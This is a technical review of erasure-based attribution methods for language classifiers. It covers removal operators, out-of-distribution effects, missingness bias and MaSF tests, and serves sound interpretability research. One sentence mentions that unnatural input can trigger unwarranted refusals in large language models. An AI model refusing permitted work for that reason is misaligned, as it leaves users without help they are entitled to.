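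| Habit on broken text | Review and removed word | Confidence left, neutral gap | Confidence left, actual | Score, neutral gap | Score, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | "Their soup was excellent", without "was" | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Overconfidence | "Their soup was excellent", without "excellent" | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Skew towards negative | "Their soup was excellent", without "was" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
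| Skew towards negative | "The service was dreadful", without "dreadful" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues expect the first kind of error, in which unimportant words look important. They scored each word by the change in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, when it was replaced. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored an average of 0.175 when replaced with a padding token, but 0.053 when the predictions were averaged over likely substitutes. Part of the gap may arise because the language model that generates the substitutes often produces the original word, which shrinks that word's score.

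Overconfidence has the opposite effect and hides words that matter, as with "Broncos".

When removing parts of an input skews a classifier towards one class, irrelevant parts can look important or important parts can look irrelevant, depending on the input's label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) calls this systematic skew missingness bias and shows it in a classifier of brain scans. The classifier correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan but predicted "healthy" when irrelevant regions were masked, although the tumour was still visible. The skew persisted when the masking avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. With such a classifier, masking irrelevant regions of a tumour scan can change the prediction, which makes those regions look important. In a healthy scan, masking pushes the model further towards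 its existing prediction, so regions it relied on can look irrelevant.

These errors also distort the measures for sets of words. If damage lowers the model's confidence whichever words are deleted, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rise, which makes an explanation look better on the first measure and worse on the second. Overconfidence on damaged sentences lowers both and has the opposite effect. An explanation that does well on one measure and badly on the other may therefore reflect how the model responds to damage more than which words were chosen.

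*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can trigger unwarranted behaviour in large language models, such as a refusal. The probability of the original answer would then fall sharply, even if the missing word had little to do with that answer. A model may also rely on knowledge stored in its parameters rather than on the text, so its answer can stay the same when a passage containing the evidence is deleted.

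### Which question is the test meant to answer?

Unfamiliar inputs don't need to be corrected for in a stress test that measures how a model responds to them, such as whether it stays confident when a question has lost its subject. Such a test is most useful when the damaged text resembles what the model might receive in use, such as a hurried or incomplete query. The results describe how the model handles fragments and shouldn't be presented as a ranking of the words in the complete text by importance.

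Whether erasure is suitable for explaining a single prediction depends largely on who needs the explanation. A person disputing a decision wants to know what the model relied on when given the whole document. Any effect of the sentence being broken is then an error in the explanation, and the objection from social misalignment applies. A developer may only need to know what the existing model does when a word is absent, and plain erasure shows this exactly for the chosen removal operator.

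Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, argue that fine-tuning a model on damaged inputs tests whether it would be faithful if it understood such inputs, whereas an audit should examine the model as deployed. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem only if the model they train on damaged inputs is also the one deployed.

The case for a remedy, or at least a control, is strongest when comparing explanation methods. Hooker and colleagues found that three common gradient-based methods seemed to work when the model was not retrained, but did no better than random choices when it was. Hase and colleagues found that training on damaged inputs changed the scores of a method that tries random sets of words and keeps the best. On BoolQ, the method's comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points. They conclude that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs because it is easier to find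 words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The two sets of models may also rely on different words, so the fall may not be due to that effect alone.

Retraining has its own problems as a way to evaluate explanations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that Hooker and colleagues' benchmark has a persistent bias related to how blurred the attributions are. A control that takes less computation is to compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty did this for written reasoning, removing steps instead of words. In one case with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comprehensiveness was 0.95, a high score, but the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time because removing almost any steps damaged the output.

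Even this control depends on how one removes the tokens. In another test, Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention from a Llama-3.2 model. When they deleted the rest of the text, these tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random tokens in 86.4% of comparisons. When they instead filled the gaps with tokens from other examples, the figure was only 42.6%.

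## Choosing how to remove a token

The choice of removal operator can reverse a result, as it did for Basu and Chakraborty, so it needs as much thought as the choice of explanation method. Some operators also add information to the sentence.

### What each operator does inside a transformer

BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with longer pretraining) and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token an embedding and keeps track of its position. BERT records the position by adding a second list of numbers to the embedding, with a different list for each position. Each layer then updates every token by mixing in information from the others, a step called attention. For each token, the model computes weights that add up to 1 and set how much the token takes from each position.

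The table shows what happens when different operators remove "never" from "The film is never dull", counting "The" as position 1.

| Removal operator | What the model receives | Position of "dull" | Can other tokens attend to the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film is dull | 4 | There is no gap |
| Mask token | The film is (mask token) dull | 5 | Yes |
| Unknown token | The film is (unknown token) dull | 5 | Yes |
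| Padding token | The film is (padding token) dull | 5 | Yes |
| Zero vector | The film is (zeros) dull | 5 | Yes |
| Attention masking | The film is (never, hidden) dull | 5 | No |
| Infill | The film is very dull | 5 | Yes |

Deletion moves every later token forward, so "dull" is now encoded at position 4 and stands next to "is". Nothing in the input shows that a word is missing. Here the reduced input is an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning.

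Replacing a word with the mask token keeps every other word in place. A fine-tuned classifier may still partly fill in the hidden word, as it learned to do in pretraining.

The unknown token stands for text that the vocabulary cannot represent. It rarely appears in BERT's input because BERT can build most English words from smaller pieces. The padding token is common, but the attention mask normally excludes it. If a padding token is placed in the middle of a sentence and the model can attend to it, the model has to process an embedding that it had little training in using.

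One way to remove a token is to replace its embedding with a zero vector. BERT still adds the position embedding, so the result isn't all zeros. This method is easy to confuse with inserting the padding token, which has index zero in BERT's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues call their baseline "zero erasure", but they insert the padding token.

Attention masking, which doesn't use the mask token, leaves the text unchanged and stops the other tokens from attending to the removed one. Hase and colleagues, who introduced it as a removal operator, set the attention weights for that token to zero and rescale the rest. Suppose the attention weights from "dull" to the five words are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, in order. Masking "never", the fourth word, sets its weight of 0.3 to zero, and dividing the others by the remaining 0.7 gives 0.14, 0.43, 0.14, 0 and 0.29. The visible positions still jump from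 3 to 5, so the model could in principle detect the gap.

An infill is a word that a masked language model proposes to fit the context, so the classifier runs on a complete sentence. The proposed word may be "very", which reverses the verdict on the film, or "never" again, which changes nothing. Input marginalization handles this variation by averaging the classifier's predictions over many infills.

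### How five operators affect accuracy

Hase and colleagues compared deletion, the mask token, the zero vector, attention masking and infilling. They fine-tuned BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained ten classifiers with different random seeds for each model and dataset pair, using 10,000 training examples per task. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from validation examples and measured how far accuracy fell.

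Hase and colleagues chose tokens at random, independently of the operator, so if accuracy falls further with one operator than with another, they attribute the difference to how unfamiliar the operator makes the input. They did not test the unknown token or the padding token.

Attention masking and the mask token did best. The table gives the largest gaps they report, in percentage points of accuracy.

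| Comparison | Classifier | Dataset | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best operator over third best | BERT | SNLI | 1.61 |
| Best operator over third best | RoBERTa | SNLI | 5.48 |
| Best operator over third best | BERT | SST-2 | 2.42 |
| Best operator over third best | RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |
| Mask token over zero vector | BERT | SST-2 | 10.45 |
| Attention masking over deletion | RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |

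Infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. All the gaps in the table are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0008 or less, but they are maximums, so the typical gap is smaller. For BERT on SNLI, at least three operators were within 1.61 points of one another. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was worse than attention masking but was not the worst operator. It was probably third-best, because the figure of 4.72 appears twice.

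For a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning, Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token. In later experiments, they ran LIME with attention masking instead of its usual deletion. Counterfactual training, which adds inputs with tokens removed to the fine-tuning data, nearly eliminates the differences between removal methods.

### What accuracy measures besides familiarity

Accuracy can fall because the classifier handles an unfamiliar input badly, or because it correctly classifies an input whose meaning has changed. Suppose "The film is never dull" becomes "The film is very dull". The new sentence is normal English, and a good classifier should call it negative, but that answer counts as an error because the original was positive.

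In an example from Kim and colleagues, replacing the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with "not" lowered their classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.979 to 0.457, which changed the prediction. The new sentence is readable English, and the classifier was right to respond to it. BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, but such words become more of a problem when half the sentence is missing and the context no longer rules them out.

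The poor result for infilling therefore doesn't show that infilled text is unfamiliar. Infills add words that may contradict the label, whereas the other four operators add no words at all. (Deletion can also reverse a meaning, as with "never".)

The comparison also put infilling at a disadvantage. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues made ten reduced copies of each example, removing a different random set of tokens each time, and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Infilling took far more computation, so they used only one random set of missing tokens per example. They averaged over ten infills, but all ten kept the same original tokens.

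Voting over ten copies can improve accuracy a great deal. Even with 80% of the tokens removed, a given word has an 89% chance of surviving in at least one copy. If each copy of a film review had a 70% chance of being classified correctly, independently of the others, the majority vote would be correct about 90% of the time, with ties broken at random. The real gain would be smaller because copies of the same review are not independent, but voting did not improve accuracy at all with infilling.

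The infills may also be poor at the higher removal rates. BERT's pretraining hides only 15% of tokens, so the model has little training in completing sentences that have lost most of their words. Kim and colleagues stopped at 20% when they used BERT's proposals to evaluate explanations, because they expected its predictions to get worse beyond that.

The zero vector, the mask token and attention masking all leave the same words in the same positions, so lost information can't explain much of the zero vector's 10.45-point gap. BERT apparently handles zeros worse than masks. The result for deletion is harder to interpret because deletion also discards the positions of the missing words, which may be useful information.

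Damage can also leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on the predicted class, while leave-one-out uses the classifier's confidence. When Kim and colleagues replaced the comma with the padding token, confidence fell by 0.089 but the prediction stayed positive. An operator could lower confidence by a similar amount on most sentences and still rank well in Hase and colleagues' comparison. That comparison also removed at least a fifth of the tokens, so the ranking may not hold when only one word is removed.

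### Is the mask token too unfamiliar to use?

Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their experiments because it doesn't appear in a classifier's fine-tuning data. This makes the token out of distribution under the definition Hase and colleagues use, but it was one of the two best operators they compared.

The two positions can be reconciled because tokens absent from the fine-tuning data can disturb the classifier to different degrees. The mask token appeared an enormous number of times in BERT's pretraining, and fine-tuning evidently did not erase everything the model had learned about it. Zeros were absent from both stages. Hase and colleagues had also used a lone mask token to illustrate the OOD problem, so their recommendation means only that the mask token does less harm than the alternatives.

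The objection is stronger for models without this kind of pretraining. Besides BERT, Kim and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. Neither learned to predict masked tokens, so their training would not have given the mask token a meaning.

The same reasoning counts against the operators that Kim and colleagues did test. They included the unknown token to check that any fixed replacement causes the problem. They replaced the highest-scoring words one after another and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where a smaller area means the scores were better at finding important words. Scores based on the unknown token did about as well as scores based on padding, with an area of 0.517 compared with 0.528.

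### Language models that never learned a mask token

Most current large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Removing a word therefore affects only what the model computes at later positions. These models are trained to predict the next token, so they normally have no mask token with a learned meaning. The model may process a typed "[mask]" as ordinary text, and a new token added to the vocabulary starts with an untrained embedding.

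Many of these models, including Llama models, also encode the distance between tokens instead of numbering positions. Deleting a token brings the text on either side one step closer together, but the distances within each side stay the same.

Recent papers differ on what to use instead. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in questions to vision-language models with the padding token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking because deletion would shift token positions and require tokenizing the text again. In a decoder-only model, the mask should be in place while the model processes the prompt. Otherwise, later tokens may carry information about the word even after it is hidden.

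*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token, such as "green" in "He is a green hand". It describes this as removing the word's meaning without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts. A direct comparison in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) casts doubt on that description. The comparison used Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model with about two billion parameters.

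Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b on SST-2, one fine-tuned on the task and the other an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. They removed the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and measured the probability the model assigned to the result. They counted an input as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution inputs for the off-the-shelf model, averaged over five removal levels and 200 sentences.

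| Removal operator | Tokens chosen by gradient size | Tokens chosen by leave-one-out | Tokens chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention masking | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Infills from Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Infills from GPT-J-6B | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on inputs with random parts missing. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained two language models, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-J-6B, to fill gaps in sentences from the dataset.

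This order, with infilling first and the mask token close to last, is almost the reverse of Hase and colleagues' ranking. The difference is partly due to using probability as the measure. A mask token is improbable in a sentence, so it scores poorly whether or not it disturbs the classification. Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but gives the model less context for predicting each word, which lowers the probability even if the model handles the gap sensibly. Neither comparison establishes how much each operator distorts the attribution scores.

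For the fine-tuned version, no operator put more than 2.3% of inputs over the threshold. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. But they cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such damage. The low figures may mean that the detector had stopped working, so they are weak evidence that a fine-tuned Gemma treats broken sentences as normal.

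The choice of operator can also change which attribution method ranks best. For each sentence, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how many tokens they had to replace to change the prediction. With the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar whichever operator they used. With the off-the-shelf model, the rankings agreed well only among the infilling models, while deletion, attention masking, the mask token and the unknown token produced rankings that often disagreed.

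The infilling models all learned the task in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each was also given the label that the new sentence should have and generated text intended to match it. This suits a test of how easily a prediction changes, but it doesn't show what the model would predict if a word were simply absent.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing deletion results only when every method uses the same operator. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, since every method faces the same kind of damage. The result can still depend on the operator, so for off-the-shelf models it is sensible to repeat the test with a second one.

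### Models trained to read masked text

Masked diffusion language models have a mask token with a learned meaning. Training draws a masking rate between 0 and 100%, masks each token with that probability, and has the model reconstruct the masked tokens. The model therefore trains on inputs ranging from intact sentences to nothing but masks, whereas BERT's pretraining always masks about the same small share of the text. To generate text, the diffusion model starts from masks and fills them in over several steps.

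*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the mask token in Steerling-8B, a diffusion model trained by Guide Labs, as a learned state of "no information at this position". It argues that decoder-only models lack such a state because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

Steerling-8B uses the mask token in integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves a token's embedding in small steps from a baseline to its real value and adds up the effects along the way. With e for the token's real embedding, b for the embedding of the mask token and S for the number of steps, the score is

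score = (1/S) · Σ (e − b) · g(b + (s/S)(e − b)), summed over s = 1 to S

where g is the gradient of the output token's raw score, before the model converts it into a probability. Guide Labs writes that this path runs through states on which the model was trained. Strictly, this is true only of its two ends. Halfway along, the embedding is an even blend of the mask token and a real word, and no training text contains such a blend. Replacing the word with the mask token and measuring the change in the output would avoid the blends, at the cost of one run per word.

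*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) also uses masks as the baseline, but it masks the whole prompt at once and keeps the text generated so far. The token scores then add up to the difference between the model's output with the prompt and its output with the prompt masked. Every explanation therefore depends on how the model handles a completely masked prompt beside intact text. Random masking scatters masks over a sequence and seldom produces a long unbroken run next to untouched text, so this baseline may be less familiar to the model than a single masked word.

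There is evidence that a mask token can affect a model's output even when the model was trained extensively with it. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave diffusion models 50 worked examples, ten relevant to the question and 40 distractors. The answer was a single token, so only one mask was needed after the question. They then added more masks after it and ignored the model's predictions for them. The extra masks removed nothing from the prompt, but LLaDA-8B's accuracy fell steadily as their number grew.

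Dream-7B, which started from the weights of a decoder-only model, was more robust. With about 20 extra masks, its accuracy fell by 6 points in the base version and 8 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks are less central to how Dream works because it learned to use them late in training.

Piskorz and colleagues considered whether LLaDA's accuracy fell because the arrangement was unfamiliar, since random masking rarely puts a long run of masks after a long intact text. That could explain the result for the base version, but the instruction-trained version showed a similar decline even though the arrangement is not unusual for it. The masks came after the prompt and did not replace words inside it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to erasure. In a diffusion model, a mask also marks a place where the model has to produce a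 word, which may interfere with reading the rest. The researchers substantially reduced the problem by fine-tuning the models to give the same predictions however many masks they added.

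## Checking whether the reduced inputs are out of distribution

A removal operator that suits one classifier may not suit another, so it is worth checking the combination before relying on its attribution scores. Hase and colleagues compared operators by accuracy under random removal, but accuracy can fall either because the inputs are unfamiliar or because they have lost information. The table lists five other checks that can help distinguish these causes, roughly in order of the effort they take.

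| Check | Needs labelled data? | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Masking every token | Yes | Predicted classes |
| Missingness bias | No | Predicted classes |
| Embedding tests | No | One embedding per text |
| MaSF | No | Activations in every layer |
| Disagreement between seeds | No | Ability to train the model several times |

### Masking every token

It is usually hard to know how accurate a classifier should be on damaged text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) uses the one case with an obvious answer, which is text with every token masked. Only the text's length remains, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. If a classifier does worse, as RoBERTa did on average after ordinary fine-tuning, the masks are pushing its predictions toward the wrong class.

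For a task with a single text, the prediction can depend only on length, so one run for each distinct length is enough. The baseline must use the same metric as the classifier's score. On IMDB, a balanced set of film reviews, always guessing one class gives 50% accuracy, but Madsen and colleagues list a baseline of 33% because they use macro F1. This metric averages the F1 scores of the classes, which are about 67% for the guessed class and zero for the other.

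The check is weak when the classes are balanced. On SST-2, a classifier that predicts "negative" for every string of masks would score 49%, which is too close to the 51% baseline to count as a clear failure. The two dictionary classifiers described earlier could both pass on a balanced dictionary, although they gave a lone mask different probabilities. Checking the probabilities as well as the accuracy would reveal this difference. When the input has no evidence left, a well-behaved classifier should give each class a probability roughly equal to its share of the training data.

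The baseline of always guessing one label can also be too easy to beat. In tasks with two texts, Madsen and colleagues mask only one. On SNLI they mask the premise, so the classifier still gets the complete hypothesis even at 100% masking. Guessing one label is right about a third of the time, but Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber's hypothesis-only model reached 70.10% accuracy. A classifier could therefore beat the baseline comfortably and still handle a masked premise badly. A partial-input baseline, such as the hypothesis-only model, is stricter, though a classifier trained on both sentences won't necessarily reach it.

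Passing this test shows little about inputs with 10% or 50% of their tokens masked, which most explanations use. Failing it doesn't prove that leave-one-out is unreliable, because a single mask may cause much less trouble than a whole row of masks.

### Missingness bias

One can measure missingness bias at any removal rate. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) introduced the term for image classifiers. Blacking out pixels skewed the classifiers' predictions towards unrelated classes and left them less able to use the rest of the image. It also made LIME's explanations inconsistent and no better than random ones.

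The usual measure, as Sridhar and colleagues set it out, compares how often the classifier predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs from which each feature has been removed at random with a fixed probability. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) ), summed over the classes c

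Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the classifier puts in class c, and q(c) is the share of reduced inputs. The result is zero if the shares are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a sentiment classifier splits complete reviews 50/50 between negative and positive, but splits the reduced reviews 80/20. Then

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

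The next table gives the result for other splits, again starting from 50/50.

| Split on reduced inputs | Missingness bias (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.02 |
| 80/20 | 0.19 |
| 95/5 | 0.49 |
| 100/0 | 0.69 |

A small value can therefore correspond to a noticeable skew. The order of the two distributions also matters, since swapping them in the example gives 0.22. If the classifier predicts some class on reduced inputs but never on complete ones, the result is infinite unless one first adds a small count to every class.

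The measure needs no labels and works on a model that returns only a class. Its main weakness is that it depends only on class totals. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 complete reviews positive and 50 negative. If removing words turns 20 positive predictions negative and 20 negative predictions positive, the totals stay the same and the bias is zero, although 40% of the predictions have changed. Counting the changes in each direction reveals these changes without running the model again. Like accuracy, the measure also ignores drops in confidence that leave the class unchanged.

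A high missingness bias isn't always a fault. On BoolQ, 62% of the answers belong to the most common class. A classifier that gives this answer whenever it has no evidence is behaving sensibly and passes the check on fully masked text. But if its predictions on complete inputs are split 62/38, its missingness bias is ln(1/0.62), or 0.48 nats. Sridhar and colleagues observe that the bias is strongly correlated with the fraction of features removed, and sensible guessing of this kind may explain part of that trend. The measure is easier to interpret when few features are removed. Another option is to average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, so that a classifier that assigns the two classes probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 when it has no evidence has a bias of zero.

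### Comparing embeddings, and removing whole sentences

A model's predictions may look normal even when it is processing a text unusually. An embedding test checks for this by comparing the model's internal representations of normal and reduced texts. Models such as BERT add a special token at the start of the text, and many classifiers use its final embedding as a summary of the whole input. If this embedding is unlike any that the classifier's output layer received in training, the prediction is questionable.

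Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, used these embeddings to compare removing words with removing sentences. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and made two reduced versions of each, one without a randomly chosen sentence and one without the same number of randomly chosen words. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of the originals and of each reduced set. For two sets of n points, x and y, this distance is

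W = min (1/n) · Σ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ₍ᵢ₎‖

where j(i) pairs each point in one set with a different point in the other, and the minimum is over all possible pairings. It is the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. With BERT, the distance was 8.6 for passages with words removed and 4.1 for passages with a sentence removed.

Rychener and colleagues conclude that removing sentences keeps the text in distribution. The distances alone don't establish this, because 4.1 is not zero and has no natural scale. The Wasserstein distance also can't be larger than the average distance that removal moves an embedding, because one permitted pairing matches each reduced passage with its own original. Among 10,000 passages on different subjects, the nearest original to a reduced passage is probably its own source, so the distances may mostly reflect how far each embedding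 moved. An embedding can move a long way and still represent normal text. A better comparison would take the reduced passages from one half of the data and the originals from the other half, and use the distance between the two unaltered halves as the baseline.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to detect from a text's embedding whether the text had been altered. Half the texts were unaltered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated the test with BERT and three related models on Wikipedia, newspaper articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit comments. In every case, the classifier detected the removal of five words more accurately than the removal of one sentence. For most of the models, accuracy on sentence removal was close to 50%. The exception was RoBERTa, whose embeddings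 still allowed the classifier to detect a missing sentence.

Removing a sentence left the remaining sentences grammatical, which is presumably why it was harder to detect than removing five words. The amount of missing text can't explain this result. The SQuAD passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, or 27 words per sentence, so removing a sentence took out about five times as much text.

This is a good reason to remove whole sentences when the texts are long enough and it is useful to know which sentence mattered. Removing sentences also leaves far fewer combinations to try. A passage with 137.7 words has about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ possible subsets of words, but 5.1 sentences have only about 34 subsets. Rychener and colleagues tested a sentence-removal method on models that decide whether a passage can answer a question, where the correct explanation was the sentence containing the answer. For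 one of the models, their method scored 88.55 on overlap with the correct sentence, using ten reduced inputs per passage. LIME, with its word scores added up by sentence, scored 37.70 with ten reduced inputs and 58.04 with 100. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to more familiar inputs, since ten samples are far too few for LIME to estimate the effects of more than a hundred words.

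Removing sentences doesn't help with a dataset such as SST-2, where each input is a single sentence. Rychener and colleagues think removing words may work better for short texts such as tweets, and removing paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend heavily on one another. If a remaining sentence refers back to a deleted one, the deletion damages the text's meaning but not its grammar.

A random forest trained on embeddings can learn to spot any consistent difference, even one that has no effect on the classifier's decision. High detection accuracy therefore shows that the reduced inputs are different, but not that the predictions on them are wrong. The embeddings should come from the fine-tuned version of the classifier being studied, because fine-tuning changes them.

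### MaSF, a statistical test on every layer

A test on final-layer embeddings may miss unusual behaviour earlier in the network. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaSF, a test for image classifiers that combines evidence from all layers. Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text. For each input, MaSF produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as unusual if the input comes from the reference distribution.

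The name stands for max, Simes and Fisher, the three operations it applies in turn. The version for text works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on validation data. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations. For each place in the list, record the largest value among all the tokens of the text. If one records each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers once, with 768 numbers per token, this gives 9,216 values per text and a distribution for each of them.
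2. Do the same for the test input. For each value, find the share of validation texts with a lower value and the share with a higher one. The smaller share is the p-value, so unusually low and unusually high activations both count.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, and compare the result with the results for the validation texts. This gives one p-value per layer.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, and compare with the validation texts again. This gives one p-value for the input.

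Combining is necessary because with thousands of separate tests, some would give low p-values by chance on any input. Simes's method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th smallest by m/i, and takes the lowest result. For the four p-values 0.01, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, the products are

- 0.01 × 4/1 = 0.04
- 0.20 × 4/2 = 0.40
- 0.50 × 4/3 = 0.67
- 0.80 × 4/4 = 0.80

so the combined value is 0.04. At the usual 5% level, one would call the input out of distribution because of a single extreme activation.

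Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2, so many mildly low p-values can count as much as one extremely low one. The next table compares the methods on two sets of p-values, assuming the four tests are independent.

| p-values | Combined by Simes | Combined by Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

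Each method rejects one set at the 5% level and accepts the other. Because activations in a real network are not independent, MaSF compares the combined values with those from validation texts instead of reading them directly as p-values.

Haroush and colleagues got their best results on images by using Simes within layers and Fisher across them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this combination detected 96.4% of images from unfamiliar datasets on average. Swapping the two methods lowered the figure to 90.1%, and using only the best single layer near the output lowered it to 64.7%. Switching to an entirely different image collection is probably a larger change than deleting a few words from a text. Madsen and colleagues assume that the same combination suits text.

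MaSF takes fairly little compute. For RoBERTa-base, Madsen and colleagues ran it on one graphics processor in 9 minutes for SST-2 and 15 minutes for IMDB. These times exclude computing the attribution scores, which took about 25 hours for leave-one-out on IMDB.

#### Choosing the reference data

A MaSF result is relative to the validation data. For an ordinary classifier, these should be complete texts, like its fine-tuning data. If training included masked texts, the validation texts should be masked in the same way. Even then, MaSF can give a false alarm if the validation data include too few texts at one end of the range of masking rates. On bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering dataset, MaSF classed fully masked inputs as out of distribution even for a model trained on masked text, although the model's performance on them was fine. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the validation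 data, which had very few almost completely masked texts because masking rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

Haroush and colleagues prove that their test keeps false alarms at the chosen rate, provided that the data for the final comparison are independent of the data used to train the network and build the earlier distributions. Madsen and colleagues seem to use the same validation texts at every step. Each validation text is then compared with distributions it helped to build, so new inputs may look slightly more unusual than they are. Splitting the validation data in two would avoid this.

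#### Testing the inputs the explanation actually uses

Random masking and masking by importance produce different inputs, so they need separate tests. Suppose a ten-word review contains two adjectives. Masking two random words would remove both adjectives in one case out of 45, but masking by importance would remove both every time if the attribution method ranked them highest. A classifier could therefore handle randomly masked reviews well even if it was rarely trained on ones with all their adjectives missing.

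Madsen and colleagues therefore run MaSF separately for each attribution method. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, test the result, recompute the scores on the masked text, and repeat until no tokens are left. At each masking level, they use Simes's method again to combine the p-values of all test inputs into one. A low combined p-value means at least some of the inputs are out of distribution.

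This last step can miss a small number of very odd inputs. The sizes used for bAbI-2 are 2,000 validation texts and 1,000 test inputs. With 2,000 validation texts, a valid p-value for a single input can't be lower than 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. For 1,000 test inputs, Simes's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 1,000, which gives 0.5. At least ten inputs would have to reach the minimum before the combined value fell below 0.05, so the individual p-values are worth checking too.

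#### A high p-value is not proof

MaSF assumes that an input is in distribution and tests for evidence against that assumption. A p-value of 0.40 means that the test found no such evidence. It does not mean that the input is in distribution, or that it has a 40% chance of being so. Madsen and colleagues stress that no statistical test can prove that an input is in distribution, and they recommend using several different tests.

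Each test measures only part of the model's behaviour. MaSF keeps the largest activation across all the tokens, so it misses an unusual value at one token if another token has a higher one. Deleting tokens leaves fewer values to choose from, which could make a text look unusual merely because it is short. Haroush and colleagues add that no single test can be best against every kind of unusual input. They suggest keeping a set of specialised detectors and adding to it as new kinds appear.

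MaSF also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. Activations can stay within their normal range while the classifier gives the wrong answer, so Madsen and colleagues use MaSF together with ordinary performance measures.

### Disagreement between training seeds

Hase and colleagues argue that the random seed can strongly affect a model's output on unfamiliar inputs. One check is therefore to train several classifiers that differ only in their seed and measure how much their outputs differ on the same reduced inputs, using their differences on the complete inputs as a baseline. If the classifiers agree on complete texts but not on reduced ones, as the two dictionary classifiers did, the attribution scores depend partly on the seed.

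Average accuracy cannot replace this comparison. Madsen and colleagues trained five models per dataset and reported means with confidence intervals, which show how similar the models' accuracy is but not whether they make the same mistakes. Two sentiment classifiers that are each 70% accurate on reduced reviews could agree on every review or disagree on as many as 60% of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 42%. Anyone who has trained several models can calculate the actual disagreement rate from the models' stored predictions.

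Feng et al. and Longpre et al. compared models in ways that come close to this check. But both studies used texts selected by input reduction to preserve a prediction, and models may agree more on those texts than on the reduced inputs of LIME or leave-one-out.

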